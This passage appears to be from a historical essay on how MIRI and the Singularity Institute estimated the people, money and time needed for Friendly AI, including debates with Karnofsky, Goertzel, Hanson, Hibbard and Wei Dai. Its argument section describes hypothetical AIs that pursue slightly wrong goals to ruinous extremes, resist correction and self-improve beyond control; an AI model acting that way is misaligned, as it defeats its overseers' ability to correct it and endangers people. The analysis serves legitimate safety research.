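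The three stages differ in how well anyone can estimate them. Engineering is mostly routine work once the mathematics is finished. A well-stated mathematical problem still needs insight, but mathematicians know what would count as a solution. With a philosophical problem, people don't know even that. Nobody in 1800 could have estimated how many people it would take to produce Pearl's mathematics, because nobody could have said what the finished product would look like. Much of Friendly AI was still at the philosophical stage in 2013, so an estimate for the later stages would have covered only the easier part.

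The causality example may also make MIRI's approach look better than it is, because Muehlhauser picked a problem that passed through all the stages, and many philosophical problems have not. Problems also need not pass through the stages in order. Engineers sometimes build something that works long before anyone has a good theory of it.

### The case for giving no estimate

Estimating effort requires a list of tasks, and MIRI had only part of one. Researchers who expect each answer to raise further questions cannot reliably count the questions at the start. Muehlhauser wrote that Yudkowsky's version of Friendly AI research broke down into "dozens of sub-problems", and that finding and formulating them was hard work that benefited from several years of specialising. Yudkowsky said, for example, that readers could not have understood the tiling paper's problem with probabilistic agents until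 the earlier chapters had dealt with the simpler, logical kind.

The overconfidence of the Dartmouth proposal, and of the Institute's own plans in 2001, is another good reason not to estimate a total number of years. By 2013 the Institute's researchers had learned to identify the parts of the problem they could not yet state, and a total would have hidden those gaps. They could still plan sensibly from one workshop to the next, dropping problems on which they made no progress. Yudkowsky also thought that much of the research had to be done in sequence, which was a reason to start before anyone knew how large it was.

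This is a convincing reason not to name a date, but a weaker one for not giving even a very wide range, because MIRI's plan depended on finishing in time. On 27 October 2013, according to MIRI (2014), Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser discussed their strategy with Karnofsky, Steinhardt and Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic. In the transcript, Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2014), Yudkowsky summarises the plan as gathering people who could map "all the theoretical problems between here and there" and finding the money to pay them. Muehlhauser thought that the easiest and fastest route to general AI was probably "some massive kluge of machine learning and narrow AI algorithms". A team that builds for safety from the start would therefore take longer than its least careful rivals. A range of ten to two hundred years would have been useless as a schedule,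 but it would have shown donors how much the plan depended on those rivals being slow.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson told Muehlhauser in 2013 that AI was probably centuries away and that it was hard to know what could help so far in advance. He said his view of the most pressing tasks would almost certainly have been different if he had seen a significant chance of AI within a few decades.

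### The figures from 2013

The April strategy statement, the review of the year's Friendly AI research and *From Philosophy to Math to Engineering* contain no total for the people, money or years that Friendly AI would need. The figures that MIRI did give, or that its staff gave shortly before the change of name, are about much smaller things:

| Figure | Kind of claim |
|---|---|
| Up to $230,000 from the winter appeal of 2012 to 2013 | Fundraising target |
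| About $5,000 for each further workshop | Budget |
| Two workshop participants to join the staff in early 2014 | Hiring expectation |
| About two months of researchers' time for the tiling paper | Record of work done |
| One full-time researcher, Yudkowsky, on a full-time staff of five at the end of 2013 | Record of staffing |

The first of these comes from the Singularity Institute's *December 2012 Newsletter* (2012), which promised that major donors would match gifts up to $115,000. The Institute hoped to raise this amount for its research programme that winter, and no one presented it as the cost of a solution.

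In the October conversation, Yudkowsky said that getting useful work out of an AI somebody had already built in an unsafe way might take "an additional 50 years of research". He qualified this with "maybe" and was not forecasting how long Friendly AI would take.

The two months spent on the tiling paper are the closest thing to a measure of the effort each sub-problem would take. If there were 24 sub-problems and each took two months to write up, one researcher would need four years to describe them all. Muehlhauser did not make this calculation, and the paper contained new results as well as a description. MIRI was also already trying a quicker method, in which Yudkowsky posted rough explanations on Facebook and Robby Bensinger and others rewrote them for LessWrong. Still, four years is a fair indication of how long one full-time researcher would have needed just to state the problems, without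 solving them.

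## Why each estimate was revised

The figures in the four positions are a mix of deadlines, forecasts and budgets, and a table comparing them would have no total in many of its cells.

| Position | People | Money | Time | What its authors thought they already knew |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2000 (Yudkowsky) | Two developers at first and a couple of dozen staff later, with volunteers and a new industry doing most of the work | Starting budget of $100,000 to $300,000; $100 million to $1 billion or more to move quickly | Deadline of 2010, preferably 2005 | The outline of a seed AI |
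| September 2000 to 2004 (Yudkowsky and the Institute) | A small private team, size not given | No total | Forecast of 2005 to 2020, probably 2008 or 2010 | Most of a seed AI design and, at first, how to make it Friendly |
| 2005 to 2012 (Yudkowsky and the Institute) | A few exceptional mathematicians, number not given | Rough budget of several million dollars a year for a future project | None | Some of the questions a theory of Friendliness had to answer |
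| 2012 to 2013 (the Institute) | Four to thirteen researchers at each workshop; no total | About $5,000 per workshop; no total | None | How to state a few of the problems mathematically |

Only the first revision made the job look smaller. After 2002 the Institute said the work needed more theory and people with rarer abilities, and it stopped giving a finishing date. But its estimate of the money needed did not return to its earlier level. At $5 million a year, a team would take twenty years to spend $100 million, Yudkowsky's earlier minimum budget for a fast project. By 2011 the Institute believed it was short of knowledge and talent, which are harder to buy than programmers' time.

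### The lower estimate of 2000

In the note he added to *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky attributed the new strategy largely to "improvements in the understanding of seed AI". He had wanted an industry because he thought a closed project would spend all its money on tools and a few simple algorithms. If a better design needed less original programming, a private team might be able to afford it, and the main argument for open source would disappear. He did not mention any danger from publishing the code. His July 2001 defence of a closed project was also about coordination between programmers.

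The dates fit his explanation. He released the second version of *Coding a Transhuman AI* in May 2000, two months before he and the Atkinses founded the Institute, and declared much of the old plan obsolete in September. But he had not tested his new understanding in a program. In January 2001 he was still measuring his progress by how close he was to a "first line of code". A designer who sees how the parts of a system fit together may be right to expect less work. He may also expect less work because he hasn't yet reached the difficult parts, and nobody can tell which is true from the design alone.

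Yudkowsky gave more reasons in his January 2001 message about 2008. He was replying to Jim Fehlinger, a subscriber who remembered Yudkowsky's estimate for the Singularity moving from 2035 to 2025 to 2008. Yudkowsky first mentioned his discovery that he could build the AI on a Beowulf network, then his lower estimate of the computing power a mind needs. He added that nanotechnology had advanced much faster than he expected and that, to a lesser extent, so had cognitive science and other people's commercial AI.

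His last reason was that he had changed the question. He used to ask how ridiculous it was to imagine ever receiving Social Security, the American state pension. Now he asked when he would have to do something if he wanted to do it before the Singularity. Anyone who plans to finish a task before an event of uncertain date will assume an early date, so part of the move from 2025 to 2008 came from choosing a more cautious point in the range, without new evidence about AI.

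The new computing estimate, which rested on a single argument about neurons, could explain almost all of the shift to 2008. Yudkowsky had previously expected machines to reach human equivalence, at 10¹⁷ operations a second, in 2025. If the computing power that a given sum can buy doubles every eighteen months, a common version of Moore's law, a thousandfold reduction in the power required saves about ten doublings, or fifteen years. A ten-thousandfold reduction saves about thirteen doublings, or twenty years. That would bring the date forward from 2025 to between 2005 and 2010, a range that includes 2008. Yudkowsky did not set out this calculation in the message.

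Even with the reduced requirement of 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ operations a second, the cluster would still have been expensive in 2001. If a one-gigahertz chip performs a billion simple operations a second, it would have needed 10,000 to 100,000 chips. By 2008, at the same rate of doubling, about 400 to 4,000 would be enough. A seed AI might need fewer, since it starts below human ability, but nobody knew how many fewer.

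This arithmetic is not about the number of programmers, because a team with a computer a thousand times faster than it needs still has to write the program. The hardware argument supports the earlier date much better than it supports the smaller team. The only reason given for the smaller team is Yudkowsky's confidence in his improved design.

### Why Friendliness became a condition for starting

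In 2000 Yudkowsky expected the AI's goals to take little separate work. He later recalled, in *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, that he had thought of the Singularity as "too smart to be corrupted or lost". He had believed that humanity might die before the Singularity, but that the Singularity would go well if it happened. Someone who believes this has a strong reason to hurry and little reason to spend years on the AI's goals, because he expects the superintelligence to find the right ones by itself.

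Yudkowsky gave up the belief in stages. In *My Naturalistic Awakening*, another essay from 2008, he recalled that in 2001 he had recommended Friendly AI "just to be sure". He thought designers should choose a design they knew would be Friendly over one they were unsure about. He was not yet certain that a superintelligence could devote itself to turning everything within reach into paperclips, a standard example of a goal that leaves people out. The estimate rose sharply when he began to treat Friendliness as a necessary condition, which can prevent a project from starting, rather than a precaution, which adds work to it.

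By his own account, Yudkowsky changed his mind because of an unfinished science-fiction story. After he published a draft of *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, Emil Gilliam had asked whether his AI was too much like a human mind. Yudkowsky answered that engineers probably could not build a completely alien mind, because they would not understand it while building it. Then, for the story, he invented a device that produces a chosen outcome by purely physical means, without thinking. He compared it with evolution and human intelligence and noticed that all three steer events into a narrow range of possible outcomes. He called anything that does this an optimization process.

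The device helped because nobody expects such a machine to reconsider its target. Once Yudkowsky pictured an AI the same way, he could see roughly what his 1997 design would have done. It would have wiped out humanity and converted everything it could reach into general-purpose tools, such as computers with no programs to run and energy stores with no use.

The argument for doing the theory first runs as follows:

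1. An AI predicts what each available action would lead to, and ranks the results according to its goals.
2. Greater intelligence improves the predictions and finds more actions. It does not replace the ranking with a better one unless the ranking already favours that.
3. The AI's makers therefore have to supply the right goals, or a reliable way of finding them.
4. A powerful AI will push the world towards whatever scores highest, including extreme outcomes that its makers never considered. If they left something out or gave it slightly the wrong weight, the AI may sacrifice it completely.
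5. The AI will tend to keep the mistaken goals when it rewrites itself, and it may be able to stop people from correcting them.
6. So its makers need to understand the goals before they build it.

A small example shows how step 4 can happen. Suppose a program divides 100 hectares between farmland, *f*, and woodland, *w*. The residents want both, and the true value of a division to them is √(*f* × *w*), which is highest at 50 hectares each. The programmers give the program an approximate goal, 1.01*f* + *w*. This goal is nearly right close to an even split, because the residents would value another hectare of either about equally.

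A weak program that can convert only five hectares leaves 55 hectares of farmland and 45 of woodland. The true value drops from 50 to about 49.7, which hardly anyone would notice. A program that controls all the land keeps going, since every converted hectare adds 0.01 to its score. It ends with 100 hectares of farmland and no woodland, and the true value is zero. The two programs have the same error in their goals and differ only in power, but testing the weak one would have given the programmers no warning.

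The example proves only that a small error can be ruinous. Programmers who knew that people wanted a balance could have written a safer goal, and a limit of five hectares would have contained the damage. How often near misses turn out badly depends on what mistakes people make and what kinds of AI they build. A decade after adopting the argument, the Institute was still trying to find out how small the target of Friendly designs was. In an October 2013 conversation that Open Philanthropy published, Muehlhauser said he hoped technical research would show how AIs even worse than a paperclip-maker are distributed around Friendly ones among possible designs, and how much extra work it would take to get past them.

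In a comment on *My Naturalistic Awakening*, a reader called Roko also challenged the description of an AI in step 1. He thought a mind need not maximise any fixed measure of outcomes, and he had seen no evidence that self-modifying minds come to do so. Yudkowsky agreed that humans do not maximise such a measure, and added that some goals he wanted for a Friendly AI, such as preserving people's self-determination, were hard to express as one. The argument is therefore strongest for an AI that maximises something, and weaker for designs that nobody has described well enough to analyse.

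Despite these doubts, the argument is a good reason not to run a self-improving AI merely because its makers are optimistic. It doesn't show that finding a theory will take a long time, or that mathematicians are the people to find it.

### How well the 2008 essays match the earlier documents

Yudkowsky wrote these accounts about six years after the events and warned readers about his memory. People who had been there had already corrected him once. He could not bear to reread his old work, and he was unsure of the order of events, "let alone what year". *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* dates the realisation to late 2002. One commenter remembered it happening mostly a year or so earlier, and recalled being greatly relieved when *Creating Friendly AI* came out.

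The later date is more likely, given the order of events in Yudkowsky's story. Gilliam was responding to a draft that, according to Timelines Wiki, Yudkowsky announced on 7 April 2002, and the science-fiction device came after that exchange. The commenter may have been thinking of the earlier stage, when Yudkowsky accepted Friendly AI as a precaution.

In the essay, Yudkowsky describes a sudden decision to stop. He realised that he should have refused to proceed until he knew "positively that the ground is safe". He had been comparing himself with rival projects, and now saw that even the best project could kill everyone if it was not good enough. In January 2000 he had treated the danger of nanotechnology as a reason to go ahead with incomplete knowledge. He now thought that finishing first was worth something only if the AI was safe, so a near deadline could not excuse an unsafe start.

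The documents from the time support part of this. In its May 2004 bulletin, the Singularity Institute wrote that the theory of Friendliness had to be "sufficiently complete" before its project could responsibly begin, which suggests that it saw the theory as more than a precaution. But Yudkowsky was looking for bright programmers in April 2003, months after the supposed stop. In the same 2004 bulletin, the Institute claimed strong progress towards a formal theory and thought it was close enough to start forming a development team.

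In both the later recollection and the earlier documents, programming had to wait, but the length of the wait differs. Between 2002 and 2004, Yudkowsky and the Institute changed the order of the work without greatly increasing their estimate of how much remained. They greatly increased it only later, and the 2008 essays do not explain why. The most likely reason is that the theory went more slowly than the Institute had expected in 2004. In 2011, its first listed research task was still to clarify what the open problems were. The 2004 demand for a proof also helps explain why the Institute began to look for mathematicians.

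*The Magnitude of His Own Folly* gives a less flattering reason for the low early estimates. Yudkowsky thought that AI researchers and the public respected people who had code or said they were ready to write it once funded, and that anyone who admitted to not being ready immediately lost standing. He believed that he had absorbed this attitude and so had avoided admitting that he wasn't ready. If he was right, the estimates of 2000 and 2001 were biased towards readiness, regardless of what he had learned about seed AI. His account deserves some weight because it reflects badly on him, but by 2008 he was also teaching readers to admit mistakes, which may have led him to describe his change of mind as more sudden than it was.

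### Karnofsky's critique and the change of 2013

In May 2012 Karnofsky published *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute* on LessWrong, explaining why he did not plan to recommend the Institute to GiveWell's donors. He thought it had few impressive achievements or endorsements for a group with such ambitious aims. He also argued that an AI built to pursue a supposedly Friendly goal would be extremely dangerous even if its makers had a careful theory, because the theory might contain a mistake.

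He also thought the Institute had neglected the difference between an agent, which acts to achieve its goals, and a tool, which works out an answer and leaves people to decide what to do with it. His example of a tool was Google Maps, which suggests a route but doesn't drive the car. If programmers could make a very intelligent tool, they might not need a full theory of Friendliness before building it, so the objection cast doubt on the Institute's estimate as well as its reputation.

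Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky answered separately that summer. Muehlhauser accepted many of the criticisms of the organisation and described improvements it had made or begun. Yudkowsky addressed the argument about tools, saying that a planner able to search an enormous range of actions is far less transparent than a map, and that people could not check a plan just by reading it. To describe the important consequences, the program would have to identify which ones matter to people, which brings back much of the original problem. This reply is strong for plans that reshape the world but weaker for narrow questions whose answers people can test.

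The Institute turned to mathematics within a year of the critique, but the critique was probably not the main cause. The Strategic Plan had made the open problems a research goal in August 2011, and by that December Muehlhauser wanted to set them out in technical detail. In October 2013 he gave Karnofsky other reasons for moving from strategy to technical research. According to the transcript from Open Philanthropy, these were partly the reasons MIRI had announced that April, when it hoped to attract able people and leave outreach to other groups. He also thought that the Institute had to start making technical progress because nobody else would, and that some questions of strategy could be answered only by trying to build a Friendly AI. He hoped to interest mathematicians in strategy once they had come for the technical problems.

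He added that Yudkowsky's reasons were probably more concentrated. Yudkowsky had just described the mission more simply, saying that civilisation was not dealing with the problem, so the Institute should "just go do it".

Muehlhauser's reasons concern what the Institute could do better than other groups and whom it could attract. None of them is a discovery that Friendly AI was harder than he had believed, so the change of activity in 2013 does not explain why there was no total. The Institute could not list the problems in 2011 either, and the workshops mostly made this easier to see.

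Karnofsky was still unsure of the plan in October. He asked whether the Institute should be trying to build its own Friendly AI or producing research that anyone could use, whether its technical problems were likely to help in either case, and whether it was attracting the right people. The choice between building and publishing greatly affects an estimate, because a group that intends to build the AI must count all the work needed to finish it, while one that publishes research can reasonably count only its own contribution.

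Management changed in the same period. Timelines Wiki credits Muehlhauser, who became director six months before the critique, with making the Institute more professional and improving its relations with donors. A director who asks for budgets and attainable targets is likely to replace plans for solving the whole problem with plans for near-term projects such as workshops, even if his view of the problem stays the same.

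### Did the plans follow the money?

The Institute may also have chosen its plans to suit the people and funds it had, and found theoretical reasons for them afterwards. In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky expected the Institute's growth to depend more on funding than on time or progress. He wrote that if the internet entrepreneur Marc Andreessen offered ten million dollars, the Institute should expand to that size as quickly as possible, skipping the steps in between. He added that the level of funding "also changes what we're trying to do".

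Charitable foundations usually pay for particular projects that suit their own aims. If none would support the general AI, he was willing as a last resort to build an AI that taught children mathematics, although this would take longer, divert researchers and make failure much more likely. He acknowledged that the teaching program was a compromise and not the best route to a seed AI.

The money explanation fits the first revision quite well. In January 2000 Yudkowsky thought no project with realistic funding could build a mind on its own. By September he belonged to a new organisation that could not hope to fund much more than a small team, and he had concluded that a small team might be enough. This conclusion suited the organisation's finances, but that doesn't make it wrong. People may also found an organisation because they have come to think the job is feasible.

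Lack of money was also one reason the Institute kept working on AI instead of pursuing other routes. On 9 December 2002, Yudkowsky wrote that he would like to see research on enhancing human intelligence, but that it would need a solution to the legal problems and at least a hundred million dollars a year to get started. Nobody was offering that much money. A reader of *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* later quoted this message when asking whether Yudkowsky had reconsidered other routes after his change of mind. In 2004 the Institute also said that it would branch out if it could fully support several projects.

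Lack of money does not seem to fully explain the Institute's preference for theory. Theory was also cheap, since one researcher could work on it with a small salary and no programmers. But the Institute did not begin programming its seed AI when its funds increased. From December 2005 to February 2006, the investor Peter Thiel led an appeal that matched donations up to $100,000, according to Timelines Wiki. The appeal could bring in $200,000, twice what Yudkowsky had once wanted for starting work with two developers. Yudkowsky went on to spend several years writing about rationality in order to find researchers.

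In 2008 the Institute supported OpenCog, a programming project, although Yudkowsky no longer thought of AI mainly as a coding problem. It seems to have done so because Goertzel was on the staff and Google was providing money for interns. The project ran alongside Yudkowsky's research and did not lead him back to his old plan.

In 2011 the Institute appealed for more money and planned to spend part of any large increase on full-time researchers. That December, Muehlhauser imagined having a hundred million dollars and still wanted to spend it on persuading top researchers to work on the theory. More money would have increased the number of people without changing the order of the work. This fits a sincere belief that theory should come first, and is hard to explain if that belief was only an excuse for lacking money.

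Changes of belief most plausibly explain the order of the work after 2002, while staff and money explain much of its scale and several of the side projects. The evidence is weakest for 2000, when the new design and the new organisation appeared within months of each other. Dated drafts and letters from that spring would help to separate the two explanations. Yudkowsky's stated reason would be more credible if they showed him describing a small private team before he knew what support he could expect. The money explanation would be much stronger if he first worked out what the founders could afford and then reduced the design to fit.

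The most useful documents on the later change would be the improved architecture that the Institute called nearly complete in 2004 and records of the board's discussions of how to spend the 2006 donations. Programmers could still examine that architecture. If it was detailed enough to build from, the Institute held back mainly because of Friendliness. If it had large gaps, the seed AI was not ready to build either, and the demand for theory was not the only obstacle.

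## Disputes over small teams, theory before building, and research time

In 2004 the Institute called its architecture nearly complete. Outsiders could not inspect it, but they could question the plan, which was for a small team to finish the theory and then build the AI before anyone else made an unsafe one. Some who disputed the plan, such as Goertzel and Hanson, knew the Institute well.

### One architect or many specialists

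In September 2005, subscribers to SL4, a mailing list about the Singularity, argued over how many people it would take to design a general AI. Michael Wilson, a software engineer who supported the Institute's approach, would not have been surprised if the first one came from "one mad genius" architect, though others might write code to the architect's instructions and design the less central systems. Wilson had tried designing a general AI with colleagues and found that shared design did not work for anything ambitious. Like Yudkowsky in 2001, he thought the work was too hard to divide.

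Justin Corwin copied Wilson's remarks to SL4 and disagreed. He could not think of anyone who had produced both an innovative theory and the complete design of something complex. He cited Google, which began with an idea from two graduate students. Other engineers designed its computer cluster, its file system and the software that let it respond quickly, and these systems shaped the company in ways its founders had not planned. Corwin also thought that people who work alone make conceptual mistakes and get stuck, even on problems within their ability. He thought the core needed significant work from several people, though not a whole research centre.

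Stephen Reed, who worked at Cycorp, agreed with Corwin. Cycorp was building Cyc, a huge store of common-sense knowledge written in logic. About 50 people had worked there since he joined in 1999. Roughly half were programmers, and the company also needed linguists and philosophers. Reed had once hoped that one motivated person could build a general AI from published research and open-source software. After six years at Cycorp, he thought it would take a large team, because any one specialism could "entrap the sole inventor".

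Fifty people working for six years is 300 person-years, and Cyc had started in the mid-1980s, but it was still not a general AI. Reed's evidence shows how many specialists one approach could occupy, but not that a large team succeeds where a small one fails.

Wilson was counting architects, while Corwin and Reed were counting everyone who did difficult work. They could all be right if one person can design the core of a mind but dozens are needed to make it run. In that case, an organisation that looked only for the architect would badly underestimate how many people the job needs.

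Goertzel (2010), in *What Would It Take to Move Rapidly*, gave the kind of figure that the Institute never published. He wanted 33 people, including about ten AI programmers, five infrastructure programmers, five for robots and five for a virtual world. At an average of $130,000 each, they would cost $4.3 million a year, which he rounded up to $5 million to cover computers and an office. He expected to have an "AGI toddler" in five years for $25 million, though he thought it might take anywhere from three to eight years. The toddler would be a program in a robot or virtual body that people could teach and study, and it would still be far from a superintelligence.

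Goertzel based this budget on a forecast, but he had more experience than Yudkowsky had in 2000. He had been refining the design since about 1996 and had once run a research team of 45. His yearly cost is close to the "several million dollars" that the Institute's staff mentioned to Karnofsky in 2011, although the two projects had very different methods. The similarity may be due more to the price of a good small laboratory than to the difficulty of AI.

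Corwin and Reed each picked a single example that suited his argument. A study of many complex programs would provide better evidence on team size if it counted the people who made essential design decisions separately from those who carried them out.

### Hibbard and the wealthy organisations

A small team might be able to build a Friendly AI and still lose to someone richer. In *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* (2003), Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, thought that wealthy organisations would own the most dangerous systems. He expected individual researchers to have the breakthrough ideas, but companies and governments would then buy the ideas, hire the researchers or seize their work. The most powerful AIs would run on computers costing $5 billion, and their owners would give them goals such as profit or military power. He concluded that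 the public would have to demand regulation, with an agency to monitor AI development.

If he was right, the Institute's estimates had left out a large task, because a group that solved Friendly AI would also need some way to make richer developers use the solution. In *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky had instead expected the most advanced projects to have the brightest researchers, who would be the most likely to handle Friendliness well.

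Yudkowsky replied the next day. He agreed that the largest computers were the most dangerous, because people with enough computing power might produce an AI without understanding it. But he thought they could not make it Friendly without understanding it. He also thought that anyone who tried to build an AI to serve a single company or army would lose control of it, so people who fought over its values were "fighting over who gets to commit suicide". He rejected Hibbard's assumptions that AIs would grow more powerful gradually and that government workers could tell from a design whether it was safe.

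This is a good answer to the fear that a rich organisation will keep an obedient AI for itself, but it makes the danger that a rich organisation will finish first look worse. If computing power can replace understanding in building an AI but not in making it Friendly, a small careful team starts at a disadvantage. Hibbard's remedy also had a problem, because nobody in 2003 could write the rule that inspectors were to enforce. Yudkowsky said that no guidelines he could write would make a project safe unless its researchers already understood enough to have written them.

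Hibbard also complained that the Institute had not rigorously defined words such as "good", "valid" and "mistaken" in its guidelines. Yudkowsky admitted this and called *Creating Friendly AI* "confessedly incomplete". He wrote that the finished theory would have to describe everything in terms of what physically exists, what the AI senses and what computations it can perform.

Hibbard (2005), in *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory*, found that the Institute's newer account of Friendliness had removed the undefined terms but still discounted politics. His forecast is fairly easy to test by comparing the people who have the main ideas in AI with the organisations that build the strongest systems. Whether regulation would work depends instead on whether inspectors can judge a design's safety.

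### Engelbart's team as a test case

In November 2008, while debating Yudkowsky on their blog, Hanson asked how far a small team could get with a very good head start. MIRI later republished their posts as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). Hanson imagined a company called UberTool that would spend millions on a set of tools, each useful for improving the others. Its engineers would keep the best tools to themselves and use them to make better ones until the company could dominate most industries. This is much like the plan for a seed AI, except that the company would be improving a set of tools instead of a mind.

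Hanson thought Douglas Engelbart had come closest to trying it. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to create tools that would rapidly improve one another. His team built a working system of linked documents, and in 1968 he demonstrated it, along with the mouse and video conferencing, to a thousand computer professionals. He understood what such tools would look like long before most people did. But he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and his team dispersed.

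Hanson argued that most tools need thousands of small insights as well as large ones, and that the small ones usually accumulate from a large community of people who build and use the tools. He did not think Engelbart had missed a key idea, and he doubted that it would have made much difference if Engelbart had travelled through time to see a modern computer. If AI also depends on such a community, a few exceptional mathematicians could supply the large insights but not the small ones.

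Yudkowsky expected the AI to supply the rest. In comments on Hanson's posts, he attributed Engelbart's failure partly to a lack of "recursivity", or how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its own work. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) argued more fully that people had never been able to use the gains from farming, science or computers to enlarge their brains or speed up their neurons, but an AI could improve the program that does its thinking.

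He expressed the difference with a number, *k*, borrowed from nuclear physics. For a project that improves itself, *k* is how much further improvement each unit of improvement makes possible. Suppose, for illustration, that new tools make a team 10% more productive. If *k* is 0.5, further gains of 5%, 2.5% and so on follow, for a total of 10% ÷ (1 − 0.5), or 20%. If *k* is 0.9, the total is 100%. If *k* is 1 or more, the total has no limit. A team could therefore have excellent tools and still stop improving if its *k* was below 1. Engelbart's evidently was, and Yudkowsky believed that a seed AI's would be well above 1.

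Hanson and Yudkowsky agreed on many of the factors that affect whether one competitor gets far ahead. One was "lumpy design", in which quality depends more on a few crucial choices than on many small ones. Another was how easily competitors could learn from each other's work. Hanson thought information had become much harder to keep secret since early human history, and that this made it less likely that one group would get far ahead.

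Hanson also cited the career of Lenat, whose Eurisko Yudkowsky had greatly admired. After Eurisko, Lenat founded the Cyc project because he had concluded that a program needs an enormous amount of knowledge. Hanson thought that anyone who believed Lenat had made the best AI system ever should take that lesson seriously.

Engelbart is only one case, and his project ran out of money, so nobody knows how far a better-funded team would have gone. His case is still useful evidence, because he had a skilled team and working software for years, and the Institute had not yet built anything comparable. Hanson saw no sign that the tools had made Engelbart's team radically better at improving its tools.

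In 2013 Yudkowsky proposed that each side write down its growth curve mathematically and say which possibilities were already inconsistent with history. Programs that do part of their own development would provide more direct evidence, because their developers could measure whether each improvement makes the next one easier or harder to find.

### Goertzel's case for building first

Goertzel (2010) accepted that advanced AI could wipe out humanity but did not think people had to solve Friendliness before building it. In *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*, he described the "Scary Idea" as the claim that anyone who makes advanced AI without a proof of its safety will very probably end the human race. He wrote the essay after readers of his blog told him they hoped his project would fail.

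He had not found a clear argument for the claim, so he assembled one from what he had heard and read:

1. A mind picked at random from all possible minds would probably not be friendly to people.
2. Human values are complex and fragile, so an AI with roughly human values might soon lose them.
3. Once an AI reaches a certain level, it will probably improve itself very quickly, and people will have little hope of stopping it.
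4. Unless its makers have proved it Friendly, it will probably not respect people's right to exist.

Goertzel found the first premise plausible and thought the conclusion made sense for anyone who accepted all four. But he considered human values fairly robust, since they had already changed many times. He also thought rapid self-improvement was very unlikely until an AI had obviously shown the intelligence of a very able person. In *Ben Goertzel*, a LessWrong discussion of the essay, a reader objected to his version of the second premise. The reader thought the main difficulty was putting roughly human values into a program at all, and that most programmers underestimated how hard this was.

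Goertzel also doubted that anyone could produce the proof. Nobody had turned the everyday idea of safety into a precise mathematical goal. A proof about a real computer would also depend on current physics, which might be wrong. He had sketched a design called GOLEM that might provably keep its goals, but it would need far too much computing power to be practical. He suspected that any general intelligence with realistic resources would have to be somewhat unpredictable.

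The same argument had taken place on SL4 in 2005. Richard Loosemore compared the demand for a proof to asking someone to prove that no tree could ever evolve with a red smiley face on every leaf. Wilson answered that an AI designed for formal checking would resemble ordinary software more than a living thing.

In another message, Wilson explained that the designers had to prove only that the AI's aims would stay within certain bounds, not predict what it would think or do. He thought this was probably possible with unlimited computing power. He was working on whether a practical design could do it, and knew of nobody else who was. Wilson and Goertzel saw the same difficulty but judged it differently. The tiling paper of 2013 left the problem of limited computing power unsolved.

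If the bet failed, Wilson thought developers should go ahead with the best probabilistic methods they had, or perhaps try to improve human intelligence first. He wanted people to try "really hard" before calling the problem impossible, but he did not say how many years of failure would be enough. Without such a limit, nobody can put an upper bound on how long a theory-first plan will take.

Goertzel proposed starting instead with weak systems, such as artificial toddlers, video game characters and robot maids. Researchers would study the systems' ethics as well as their intelligence and develop a theory from the results. Humanity would then decide whether to build something more powerful or stop. Most sciences have grown this way, and programmers could take the first step in 2010.

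Yudkowsky's account of the first nuclear reactor shows why theory might need to come before building. In December 1942, Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago stacked uranium and graphite until the pile could sustain a reaction. Fermi had calculated that this would happen between the 56th and 57th layers, so the team had rods in place to absorb neutrons and pulled the last one out a little at a time. With the neutron multiplication factor, *k*, at 1.0006, the reaction doubled every two minutes, and the team shut it down after 28 minutes. It grew this slowly only because about 0.6% of the neutrons are released late. If *k* had been about 0.6% higher, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second. Someone who added uranium just to see what happened might have had no time to react.

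Yudkowsky warned that this was not an argument by analogy, since uranium is not intelligent. The story also partly supports Goertzel, because physicists learned about neutrons largely from experiments, including piles too small to sustain a reaction. Early AIs could be equally useful if they are capable enough for researchers to learn about ethics from them but too weak to take off, and if someone can tell when that changes. Goertzel thought that people would see the dangerous level coming. The Institute's supporters feared that an AI's good behaviour while it was weak would be poor evidence of how it would behave when it was strong.

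An anonymous reader of Goertzel's blog suggested a compromise in which programmers would build early systems but not run them until the theory was complete. They might learn something from the design work, but they would lose the experiments that Goertzel considered essential. Waiting for the theory also carries some risk because, as Karnofsky argued in 2012, the theory might contain a mistake.

To test Goertzel's approach, researchers would have to experiment on a series of increasingly capable AIs and check whether the results for each one predicted the behaviour of the next. A long run of successful predictions would favour building first. A failure in a weak system would support the Institute's fear, but it would also show that experiments can reveal such failures before they are fatal.

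### Wei Dai and the race against unsafe AI

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who often wrote on LessWrong, doubted that people of present ability could finish Friendly AI before someone built an unsafe one. In *Some Thoughts on Singularity Strategies* (2011), he accepted that humanity would want a Friendly superintelligence sooner or later, but he thought that each kind of AI must require some minimum intelligence in its builders. People seemed barely smart enough to build an unsafe superintelligence, so it would be surprising if they were also smart enough to build a Friendly one. He expected a direct attempt to fail even with unlimited money, and he thought it might well produce an unsafe AI by accident.

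He suggested that the risk of such an accident first rises and then falls with the builders' intelligence, because people of very limited ability cannot build anything dangerous and extremely able people avoid the mistake. By this reasoning, the brightest researchers of 2011 might have been smart enough to cause such an accident but not smart enough to avoid it.

Wei Dai preferred to produce more geniuses through cloning or embryo selection, while trying to delay AI until they grew up. He also considered improving the intelligence of living adults, or copying human minds into computers and improving the copies. He wrote that if, hypothetically, Friendly AI needed at least ten people with an IQ of 200, there would be little point in trying to build it first. Muehlhauser believed that almost nobody met the Institute's requirements. That could be a reason to search harder for able people, but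 it could also be a reason to depart from the Institute's plan and look for ways to produce more of them.

The plan would take decades. A child born from a selected embryo in 2012 would be 25 in 2037, and the world would have to hold back AI until then. One commenter thought that economic and political pressure would lead people to build unsafe AI within a few decades, and that smarter people would feel the same pressure. Another replied that Friendly AI would probably not be ready in time either, because unsafe AI looked much easier to build.

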